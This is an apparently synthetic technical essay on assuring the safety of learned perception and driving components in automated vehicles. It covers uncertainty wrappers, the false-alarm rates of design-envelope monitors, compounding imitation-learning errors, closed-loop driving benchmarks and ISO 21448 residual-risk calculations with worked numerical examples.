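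For scope compliance, the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is still within the intended conditions, either from fixed limits such as a map boundary or from a measure of similarity to the training data. Farhad and colleagues designed their estimate partly for this purpose. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach make a worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. The combined estimate follows from the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases:

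*P*(correct) = *P*(in scope) × *P*(correct | in scope) + *P*(out of scope) × 0,

and the uncertainty is one minus this. If the leaf's limit is 3.4% and the probability of being in scope is 98%, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.98 × 0.966, or about 5.3%. The assumption is cautious, but it takes effect only if the scope estimate drops. In front of the mirror, a scope estimate based on position and weather stays at 100%, and the wrapper reports whatever the leaf for a dry street in daylight contains.

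Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested an uncertainty wrapper on 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They added nine kinds of defect: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They used historical weather records and real street locations to decide which defects occurred together. Over sequences of ten images, the network misidentified 7.89% of the signs. A majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

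The wrapper also used the history of each series, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the current one. In 65.9% of cases it gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. Its Brier score was 0.036, compared with 0.066 for a wrapper and a network that handled each image separately.

Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as if the errors were independent. This made the estimates highly overconfident, because a dirty lens tends to cause the same mistake in every frame. The wrapper's own limit may be overconfident for the same reason, though less so. A limit of 0.72% requires at least about 960 independent images without an error, but the calibration data contained only 392 original series, each repeated with 28 sets of defects.

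All the images in this study came from inside the intended conditions, and the researchers left out the scope part of the wrapper. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) also left it out when they applied wrappers to blood cell classification in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. Both studies support the decision tree for handling known defects, but neither is evidence that a wrapper can detect when a car has left the conditions it was designed for. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that a safety argument can overestimate a system's safety if it doesn't account for use outside the intended scope.

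### Rare exits and frequent alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the car rarely leaves its design envelope. Suppose that 0.1% of driving time lies outside the envelope, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the minutes inside. In 100,000 minutes of driving:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 95 | 5 | 100 |
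| Inside the envelope | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general, if *π* is the share of time outside, *s* the share of exits that the monitor catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then

*P*(outside | alarm) = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. Catching every exit instead of 95% of them would hardly help, since the share of real alarms would stay at 9%.

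When the monitor raises no alarm, the chance that the vehicle is outside its design conditions falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%. But that figure depends on the monitor's 95% detection rate, which engineers can measure only with conditions they have thought of or recorded. Suppose that 90 of the 100 minutes outside the design conditions are snow and the other 10 involve conditions nobody listed. A monitor that detects all of the snow and half of the rest also has an overall rate of 95%, but all the minutes it misses are in unpredicted conditions. A team that tests this monitor only on snow will measure a rate of 100%.

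Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms if their causes change from moment to moment. It helps much less if a low sun or an unusual tunnel keeps triggering the monitor, and it delays the response when the vehicle really has left the conditions it was designed for.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The danger comes from wrong outputs, and these only partly coincide with leaving the envelope, which all these calculations treat as the event to detect. Most of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested found cars in unfamiliar fog almost as well as on clear days, and even the best of them missed many people in familiar clear weather.

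Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects rather than how many unfamiliar inputs it recognises. In their experiments, very good results at recognising unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that did best at that task was not necessarily the best at catching errors. Similarly, in the drone study *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain*, filtering inputs by ODD could not by itself safeguard a person detector.

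Engineers still have reasons to monitor the envelope rather than errors. To judge a monitor by the errors it catches, they need labelled examples of errors, which they do not have for unpredicted conditions. Even when an output in heavy snow is correct, nobody has gathered evidence for it. The worst-case assumption in the uncertainty wrapper almost certainly misdescribes how detectors behave in snow, but it prevents designers from relying on performance they have not measured. It also makes the car discard many correct outputs.

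Using both criteria for different purposes seems sensible. An attribute check can enforce the limits of the ODD regardless of how accurate the detector is beyond them, while engineers tune an image monitor to catch errors in conditions they have labels for. Neither gives a measured level of protection against the mirror.

### After an alarm

A car can respond to some alarms with measures milder than stopping. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes such measures for a car following another. A learned component estimates how well the road grips the tyres of the car in front. If the estimate is too low, the following car underestimates how sharply the leader can brake and drives too close. The simplest measure replaces any estimate that is too uncertain with the worst case.

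At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a lead vehicle needs about 68 metres to stop if its grip coefficient is 0.3, and about 20 metres if it is 1.0. Replacing an uncertain estimate of 0.3 with the worst case of 1.0 therefore adds about 48 metres to the following distance. Alternatively, the system can use the probability that each possible value is too low to pick the smallest value that is safe enough. If that value is 0.7, the extra distance is about 39 metres. The system can also tolerate more uncertainty where an error would do less harm, such as at very low speed.

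When a pedestrian detector is uncertain, the car cannot simply assume the worst, because it would never move if it assumed that a person stood wherever the detector might have missed one. It can still slow down, which shortens its braking distance and gives its sensors more time, or it can give more weight to another sensor.

How a system should respond when it detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for depends on whether a person is driving. In a car with only automatic emergency braking, the system can switch itself off and warn the driver. With a false alarm rate of 1%, drivers would lose its protection for 1% of the time they spend within those conditions, which may be tolerable. A car without a driver has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping at the side of the road. If each false alarm led to a stop, a robotaxi driving ten hours a day would make about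 six unnecessary stops a day.

Stopping has risks of its own. Another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind, passengers may step out into traffic, and a stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the expected harm from driving on outside the envelope, and *S* the expected harm from stopping. If driving on inside the envelope does comparatively little harm, stopping is the better choice when

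*q* × *H* > *S*.

With *q* at 9%, stopping is justified only if continuing to drive outside the envelope is more than about eleven times as harmful as stopping. That may well be the case in heavy snow on a busy street but not in a light drizzle just over the permitted limit. Slowing down has a much smaller *S*, so a car can slow down on weak evidence and stop only if the alarm persists or a second monitor agrees.

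The manoeuvre also needs perception. To pull over, the car has to find a free space and check for cyclists, possibly with the same detector that the monitor has just flagged. Stopping in the lane requires less of the detector but leaves the car in a worse place. Designers can reduce this dependence by using a separate, simpler sensor system for the stop, or by triggering the alarm while the detector is still within the conditions for which they have evidence. An early alarm is possible when snow gradually thickens or the car nears the edge of the mapped area, but not when someone carries a mirror out from between two parked vans.

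## What differs when the learned component steers and brakes?

A pedestrian detector only outputs boxes, and conventional software, which engineers can read, uses them to control the brakes. In some vehicles, a learned component also chooses the path, the steering angle or the braking force. An end-to-end model computes a path for the next few seconds directly from camera images.

A learned component that steers and brakes partly determines its own next input. Suppose engineers train a lane-keeping controller on recordings of a skilled driver who rarely strays more than 20 cm from the centre of the lane. In use, the controller steers slightly too far left, and the next image shows the road from 40 cm off centre. The recordings contain almost no such images, so the next steering angle is less reliable and may take the car further from the centre. The street, the weather and the speed can all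 stay within the covered conditions throughout, and a monitor that checks only those would raise no alarm.

### How small errors compound

Researchers call it imitation learning when a controller learns to copy recorded driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell on how much its errors can cost. Divide a drive into *T* steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the average probability, over the steps of the expert's own drives, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert. If *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, then

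*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

Until its first deviation, the learner passes through the same states as the expert. The chance that it first deviates at step *t* is therefore at most its error probability at that step, and these error probabilities add up to *T*ε. In the worst case, every step after the deviation has a cost of 1. At most *T* steps remain, so the extra cost is at most *T* × *T*ε.

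With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 10 steps out of lane. If each error put the car out of lane only for the step on which it occurred, the total would be *T*ε = 0.1. The bound of 10 is an average over all drives. About 90% of them contain no error, and in the worst case the rest go wrong early and never recover. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound to 40 but only doubles the 0.1 to 0.2.

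This is a worst case, though some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For the same ε and *T*, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

Driving errors are often easier to correct, because a driver who finds the car 40 cm off centre can steer back. If one wrong action can add at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If a wrong steering angle adds at most three steps' worth of cost, this bound is 0.3. On a mountain road without a barrier, *u* can be close to *T*, and the improvement disappears.

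The second bound also requires a different ε, the error probability in the states that the learner itself reaches, which tests on recorded driving do not measure. Suppose the lane-keeping controller agrees with the driver on all 3,000 independent recorded images. The 95% upper limit on its error rate in the driver's states is then 0.1%, but over 100 steps that limit alone guarantees only an expected extra cost of at most 10. The same result for a pedestrian detector would give a much tighter bound on its errors over the next hundred images, provided they came from the tested conditions.

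### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first, and engineers train a controller on the recordings. The controller then drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reached. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include views from 40 cm off centre and the steering angle that brings the car back.

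One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track from which the kart can fall. A simple linear controller chose the steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen, and each round of training added one lap of data. More laps did not help ordinary imitation learning, because the expert's laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds, while with an earlier method that mixes several controllers at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20.

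The theory behind DAgger requires a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks generally do not have, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. In the early rounds, a poorly trained controller also does the driving. This is harmless in a game but requires a safety driver on a road, so much of this training takes place in simulators. DAgger also does not supply experience of conditions in which nobody has driven. For example, a controller that learned to recover from drifting on dry streets has no examples of recovering on snow.

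### From a missed person to a late brake

Many vehicles combine a learned detector with conventional planning software, so a perception error must pass through several stages before it affects the brakes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) traces such an error through a simple model in which the detector processes each frame, a tracker keeps a list of objects across frames, and a planner calculates the braking. The tracker drops an object only after several consecutive frames without a detection, so it keeps the object if the detector misses it in a single frame.

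Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), a person is 20 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². It needs about 14 metres to stop. If the detector misses the person for one frame, a tenth of a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres before braking and still stops more than 4 metres short. If the detector misses the person for a full second, the car travels 15 metres before braking and hits the person at about 12 m/s. The tracker doesn't help if these are the first frames in which the person is visible, because it has no earlier detection to continue from.

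Czarnecki and Kuwajima work out a gentler case in detail. A car at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres away and brakes at 1 m/s², aiming to stop 5 metres short. Whenever the vehicle disappears from the planner's input, the car releases the brakes and accelerates back towards 15 m/s. When the vehicle reappears, the planner demands braking of

*v*² / [2(*d* − 5)],

where *v* is the current speed and *d* the remaining distance, up to the car's limit of 8 m/s². The approach takes at most 150 frames. As long as the detector misses fewer than 19 of them, in whatever order, the car does not collide. Beyond that, the possible impact speed rises with the total time missed, to 5.3 m/s at about 2.3 seconds and 10.3 m/s at about 3.6 seconds.

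The timing of interruptions also matters. In one of their examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, and so does a single badly timed interruption of 2.4 seconds. The exact limits depend on simplifying assumptions, including perfect measurement of distance and speed and no reaction delay.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive the limits by reasoning backwards from the collision to the braking, then to the tracker, and finally to the detector. They can do this because the planner follows a written formula. For the detector they have to rely on testing, and if engineers replace the planner with a neural network, backward reasoning no longer works for the planner either. Engineers may also lack a clear definition of an error for such a planner. They can check a detector's box against the actual person, but there is no single correct path around a parked van. Imitation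 learning measures error as disagreement with an expert, ε, which also counts safe alternatives as errors.

### Driving tests in unfamiliar places

A common test of a learned planner compares its path with the one a human took in a recording. This open-loop test can't reveal compounding errors, because the next recorded image is the same whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine what it receives next.

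Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) ran an early closed-loop test of unfamiliar conditions in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained driving models in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns that the town lacked. Each type of road had four to seven routes, with ten attempts per route. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the destination without a violation.

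| Model | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by Cheating, exact simulator data | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Deep Imitative Model, lidar | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Robust Imitative Planning, lidar | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The camera version of Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model had both succeeded almost every time on an established CARLA benchmark, whose scenarios were also available for training. The second row is the most informative because that model received the simulator's own record of the scene, so a perception error cannot explain why it failed on nearly every attempt.

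Robust Imitative Planning, the researchers' own method, uses an ensemble of networks that each estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. It chooses the path whose lowest estimate is highest, rather than the one with the best average, so a low estimate from one network is enough to rule a path out. This helped on all three types of road, but the car still failed on more than half of the roundabout attempts. The networks learned from the same town, so they can all give poor estimates in situations missing from that town's data.

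### Recent driving models

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, isolated the effect of a change more carefully by building 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one uses a familiar scenario and the other alters it, for instance by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. They ran seven existing learned models on every route with three random seeds.

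| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52% | 46% | 12% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% | 20% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79% | 55% | 31% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 79% | 61% | 22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85% | 58% | 32% |

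The average relative loss was 22.8%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data fell only from 97% to 95%, but the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its result mainly shows that the routes are drivable. PlanT 2.0 had the best score on familiar routes and the largest loss, although it was always given every object's position. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, the model's combined score for that scenario fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it detected cones, rather than when anything blocked the road.

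How far scores fell depended on what the altered scene required. The combined score of the four strongest models fell by 7% on average when they had to slow down for something that looked different. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed a response that was rare in training, such as waiting behind people walking along the road. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed, so better perception would not have prevented the collision.

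One scenario resembles the person with the mirror. A wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. The test had only a handful of wall routes, the simulator's images are not fully realistic, and the researchers had to think of the wall themselves. Still, the result shows that a second sensor helps only if the model has learned to act on that sensor's data in such a scene.

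Not all of these failures come from compounding errors. A model that drives straight into a wall makes its decisive mistake the first time it encounters the wall. A run in a closed-loop test can fail because of such a mistake or because of gradual drift, and the success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

### Does broad pretraining narrow the gap?

Orion and SimLingo build on models first trained on large collections of text or images unrelated to driving. Developers hope this general knowledge will help in scenes missing from the driving data. On the altered routes, the two lost 21% of their success rate on average, as did the four other models that use sensors. This comparison gives no sign of a reliable advantage, though the models differ in too many ways for it to be a controlled one. Orion's smaller loss amounts to six routes in a hundred. When people were walking in its lane,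 SimLingo, which can also describe the scene in words, often reported a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87% of those runs.

Results on real recordings are slightly more favourable. With *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of rare situations from vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, their search rules selected 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept less than a third of that. Raters scored three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10. A model's path receives the score of a nearby rated path, reduced if it strays too far from that path, but never below 4.

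| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Language model | 7.99 |

The best and second-worst models both use a language model. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra driving data from other sources clearly helps language-based models but only slightly helps diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually refining random noise. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning in words may explain the difference. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because HMVLM trained on Waymo's recordings alone and beat AutoVLA, which had two additional datasets. Poutine's developers also used the benchmark's score as the reward in training, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

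These scores cannot show whether pretraining narrows the gap, because the dataset has no matching set of ordinary situations. The test is also open-loop, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Many of the situations are predicted conditions, because most are rare instances of listed categories such as construction sites, cyclists and debris.

Training on a model's own driving has more consistent support so far. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies the idea behind DAgger to an end-to-end model. Its success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's on the altered Fail2Drive routes and comparable on the familiar ones, which would close nearly half of SimLingo's gap between the two sets of routes. The model slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, which were absent from its training, whereas SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The researchers hypothesize that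 the model learned a general habit of stopping from moments just before its own mistakes.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared further open-loop and closed-loop training on a scenario in which existing models failed. AutoVLA passed the conflict point safely in 60% of runs before further training, 23% after open-loop training and 79% after two rounds of closed-loop training. For ReCogDrive, another driving model, the figures were 15%, 43% and 86%. Open-loop training can therefore make actual driving worse, as it did for AutoVLA. The closed-loop training targeted this scenario, so the results show how well a team can repair a failure it has found, but not how the models would perform in an untested scenario.

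### A learned function simple enough to characterise

Some learned functions in vehicles are easier to assess than this. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd report that Burton and colleagues (2021) were able to make a convincing and comprehensive safety case for a simple learned function. Burton and Herd say this was possible because the function was simple and the team could determine, with high certainty, both the properties of the learning technique and the relevant properties of the environment.

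The technique was a form of learning vector quantization. In its basic version, training produces a small set of labelled points, called prototypes, and the function gives each new input the label of the nearest one. An engineer can list the prototypes and work out the label for any input by hand. The engineer can also calculate how much disturbance an answer withstands. Let *a* be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype and *b* the distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. If the input moves by some amount, no distance to a prototype changes by more than that amount, so the label stays the same as long as the input moves by less than

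(*b* − *a*) / 2.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the label cannot change until the input has moved by at least 1.5, so sensor noise that never exceeds 1 cannot change it. The calculation extends each correct test result to a whole region of inputs around it, but test data are still needed to show that the label is right. A correct result on a test image gives no comparable guarantee for a typical pedestrian detector.

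Measuring a function's uncertainty also requires knowledge of its environment. Burton and Herd cite the economist Sheila Dow's condition that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them are known with certainty. Engineers can come close to meeting this condition when a function's inputs are a few physical measurements, since they may know the limits of each measurement and can test the whole range between them. For a camera on a city street, they know neither the full range of scenes nor how often each occurs, and no choice of learning technique changes that. If the function also steers, they need to know where each output takes the vehicle next, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima know for a car braking in a straight line.

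## How much do conditions inside and outside the design envelope each add to residual risk?

Residual risk depends on how often errors occur and on what follows them, because a tracker may fill in a missed detection or a driver may brake in time. A team has to estimate both before it can compare the risk from conditions inside the design envelope with the risk from those outside it.

### From a trigger to an injury

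ISO 21448 divides the path from trigger to injury into steps. In an invented example, low sun glints off a wet road and the emergency braking system brakes for a person who isn't there. *Occurrence* is the probability that the car meets the triggering condition, which here is the glint. The needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. It can do harm only in certain situations, such as when another car is following closely, and *exposure* means being in such a situation. *Controllability* is the ability of the people involved to prevent the harm, for example by braking in time. *Severity* is the extent of the injuries if they fail to prevent it.

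An annex to the standard multiplies the later steps:

rate of harm = *R* × *P*(*E* | *B*) × *P*(*C* | *E*) × *P*(*S* | *C*).

*R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour *B*. *E* means that the situation can lead to harm, *C* that nobody controls it, and *S* that an injury of a given severity results. Suppose the system brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km. A car is following closely in 1 in 10 of these cases, its driver fails to stop in 1 in 20 of those, and 1 in 5 of the resulting collisions injures someone. The rate of harm is then one injury every 100 million km.

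Putze and colleagues object that each probability in this formula depends only on the step just before it, although earlier steps can matter too. For example, the low sun that triggered the needless braking may also dazzle the driver behind. If that driver fails to stop in 1 case in 20 in ordinary light but 1 in 5 in low sun, and half of all needless braking happens in low sun, the correct average is 1 in 8. Using 1 in 20 would understate the harm by a factor of 2.5.

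The formula also allows for only one hazardous behaviour, whereas several can lead to the same injury. Its probabilities come from field data, as if they were the same for every vehicle. In the example of ice sliding off a truck, a car that takes motorways more often is also behind trucks more often, so its exposure depends partly on its own route planning.

Putze and colleagues replace the formula with an upper limit on the probability of a harm *H*:

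*P*(*H*) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*).

The sum runs over every identified combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*. It is an upper limit because it counts an accident twice if two combinations contribute to it. Putze and colleagues state that the limit holds only if harm never arises in any other way. The sum has no term for the person with the mirror until somebody identifies that case, and leaving the term out has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero.

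Engineers can still analyse the later part of the chain for triggers they don't know. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe how to find hazardous behaviours by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to what the car is supposed to do, which gives no braking, too little braking and needlessly hard braking. Engineers can therefore identify "no braking for a person ahead" without having thought of mirrors, and work out how severe the outcome would be at 40 km/h. But they cannot work out how often a mirror appears or how often the detector then fails.

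### Splitting the rate in two

Let π be the share of driving time that the vehicle spends outside its design envelope with the function active. If *R*(in) and *R*(out) are the rates of harmful failures per hour inside and outside, the overall rate is

*R* = (1 − π) × *R*(in) + π × *R*(out).

The outside term splits further into excluded and unpredicted conditions:

π × *R*(out) = π(excluded) × *R*(excluded) + π(unpredicted) × *R*(unpredicted).

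(Listed conditions without evidence, such as the wheelchair user in light rain, also lie outside the envelope. Assume here that the team has either gathered the evidence or excluded them.)

Designers reduce the risk from excluded conditions mainly by reducing the share of time the function is active in them. Suppose it snows during 2% of driving hours and a check switches the function off in 95% of those. The function is then active in snow for 0.1% of driving hours. Designers can measure how well the check works even if they never learn the function's failure rate in snow.

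Developers have not measured what share of driving takes place in unpredicted conditions or how often the learned function fails in them, and they have no check designed for these conditions. Driving more slowly or adding a second type of sensor may well reduce this part of the residual risk, but nobody can say by how much.

The sum gives all harmful failures equal weight. If failures outside the envelope tend to cause worse injuries, for example because the car doesn't brake at all, each term also needs a weight for severity.

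### A test with no failures

In an illustrative test, a fleet of 100 cars drives about eight hours a day for a year, or roughly 300,000 hours in total. The hours are representative of later use, and no harmful failure occurs. By the zero-failure bound, the 95% upper limit on the overall rate of harmful failures is 3/300,000, or one per 100,000 hours. Of the total, 300 hours (0.1%) are outside the design envelope.

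| | Hours tested | Limit on failure rate | Share of driving time | Limit on contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 299,700 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Outside | 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Outside, after the share rises | 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 1% | 1 in 10,000 hours |

The first two rows have the same limit in the last column because the share cancels out. A group of conditions that makes up a share π of *n* test hours has π*n* hours, so the limit on its failure rate is 3/(π*n*). Multiplying this limit by π gives 3/*n*. If 270 of the 300 hours were snow and 30 were conditions nobody had listed, the limits on the two failure rates would be 1 in 90 hours and 1 in 10 hours, and each group could still contribute up to 1 failure in 100,000 hours.

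The limits for driving inside and outside the envelope do not add up to a higher overall limit as long as the mix of the two stays the same. If both failure rates were at their limits, the fleet would have had six failures on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 400. The pooled figure of 1 failure in 100,000 hours is therefore correct for the mix in which the fleet drove.

The share of driving outside the design envelope can change, though. The operator may open a service in a snowier region, or a software update may make the snow check less sensitive. If the share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the inside term hardly changes, but the limit on the outside term grows tenfold. The limit on the overall rate also grows tenfold, because the outside term alone could account for the whole rate. A team that reports only the pooled rate of "1 in 100,000 hours" cannot update it when the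 share changes, because that rate depends on the old share but doesn't show it.

More driving in the same mix of conditions would lower the limits slowly, since it would take another 300,000 clean hours to halve them. But 3,000 clean hours in snow would lower the limit on the failure rate there to about 1 in 1,100 hours. Designers who have excluded snow from the design envelope will usually prefer to improve the snow check instead.

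Separating the two contributions also requires knowing which test hours fell outside the design envelope. Weather records can identify the hours of snow, but no record shows which hours had unlisted conditions. Reviewers could watch the recordings, but they would find only the conditions a person can notice, so the share of risk from unpredicted conditions remains a guess even after the test.

### Which side is larger?

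Conditions inside and outside the design envelope probably do not contribute equally to residual risk, although the upper limits on their contributions are equal. If π is the share of operation outside the envelope, the contributions are equal only when the failure rate outside is (1 − π)/π times the rate inside. That factor is 999 when π is 0.1% and 99 when π is 1%.

Experiments suggest that the factor varies widely. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed people about 1.42 times as often at night as on a clear day. If a collision takes five independent misses in a row, the factor for collisions rises to only about 6. By contrast, the four strongest models in *Fail2Drive* all scored zero when a wall blocked the road. If a model normally fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters with an obstacle and always fails at such a wall, the factor is 1,000.

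Conditions that make up 0.1% of driving therefore probably add little risk if they only make the task harder, but they could add as much as all the covered driving if they make the function fail completely.

Whether conditions inside or outside the envelope add more risk also depends on how well the function already performs inside it. A hypothetical function spends 0.1% of its time outside the envelope and fails once per 10 hours there. If it fails once per 1,000 hours inside, failures outside make up about 9% of the total. If the team improves it to one failure per 100,000 hours inside and nothing changes outside, the total failure rate falls by a factor of ten, and failures outside make up about 91% of it. Further improvement inside the envelope could then reduce the total by at most about 9%.

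Nobody knows whether any particular vehicle has reached that stage. But the calculation suggests that evidence from an assistance system with a modest failure rate is a poor guide to where the remaining risk lies in a system that fails much less often.

### How ISO 21448 treats the two sides

The standard's process begins with the specification and a search for hazardous behaviours. Engineers drop a behaviour if people can generally control its consequences or if it does no harm. Putze and colleagues point out that a behaviour that is "controllable in general" can still have a low probability of causing harm. Engineers don't analyse dropped behaviours in later steps, so the risk sum excludes them. This omission matters little for one behaviour but could matter for many.

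For the remaining behaviours, engineers set acceptance criteria and search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause them. If the estimated risk is too high, they change the function or restrict its use, and start again. Otherwise they plan the tests.

Engineers test known and unknown scenarios separately. For a known hazardous scenario, such as a child stepping out between parked vans, they mainly verify components such as the sensors and planning software, and then the whole vehicle. They can stage the scenario hundreds of times on a test track, with a dummy in place of the child. This gives a failure rate for that scenario, which they have to combine with an estimate of how often it occurs on the road. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and driving a test fleet for a long time. This driving can reveal new triggering conditions,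 and engineers can use the hours driven to put a bound on the overall failure rate.

Excluded conditions are mostly known, because the hazard search also covers conditions outside the ODD, including foreseeable misuse such as switching the system on in snow. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, note that testers need scenarios on both sides of the ODD boundary to check whether the system recognises the boundary. In the risk sum, such a test measures the share of time that the function is active in excluded conditions, but not its failure rate there.

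The risk from unknown scenarios is harder to evaluate completely. According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but has no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. Most of the techniques derive scenarios from recordings of real traffic and concentrate on how other road users move, so they can keep varying the speed of a crossing pedestrian without ever adding a mirror to the scene.

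After release, the manufacturer has to monitor vehicles in service and check, among other things, whether its estimate of residual risk was accurate. This monitoring could reveal a change in the share of risk that comes from conditions outside the design envelope, if someone records that share.

The standard requires engineers to show, before testing goes ahead, that the estimated risk is below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A detector that performed well overall but regularly missed wheelchair users would fail the second requirement, which covers only scenarios that someone has identified.

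### From accident statistics to a test distance

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of a validation target for an emergency braking system. The hazardous behaviour is needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. The target is that the system brakes needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

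The average distance between rear-end collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*,

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* the number of rear-end collisions. To be cautious, engineers take the highest plausible *M* and the lowest plausible *A*. They can also apply a safety factor, and a correction for collisions that followed justified braking by a human driver.

The example leads to formulas without accident counts, so suppose that people in some country drive 600 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions. *B* is then 6 million km, and the highest acceptable rate is one needless braking in 6 million km. If needless braking occurs at random with a constant average rate, the distance that the test fleet has to drive without a single event is

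τ = −ln(α) × *B*,

where 1 − α is the confidence level. A fleet that allows itself one event has to drive further.

| Confidence | Events allowed | Test distance |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 million km |
| 95% | 0 | 18.0 million km |
| 95% | 1 | 28.5 million km |
| 99% | 0 | 27.6 million km |

ISO 21448 uses 67% in its example and prescribes no minimum. At that level, a system exactly at the acceptable limit would pass one test in three. By this formula, moving from 67% to 99% makes the distance about 4.2 times as long, although Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6.

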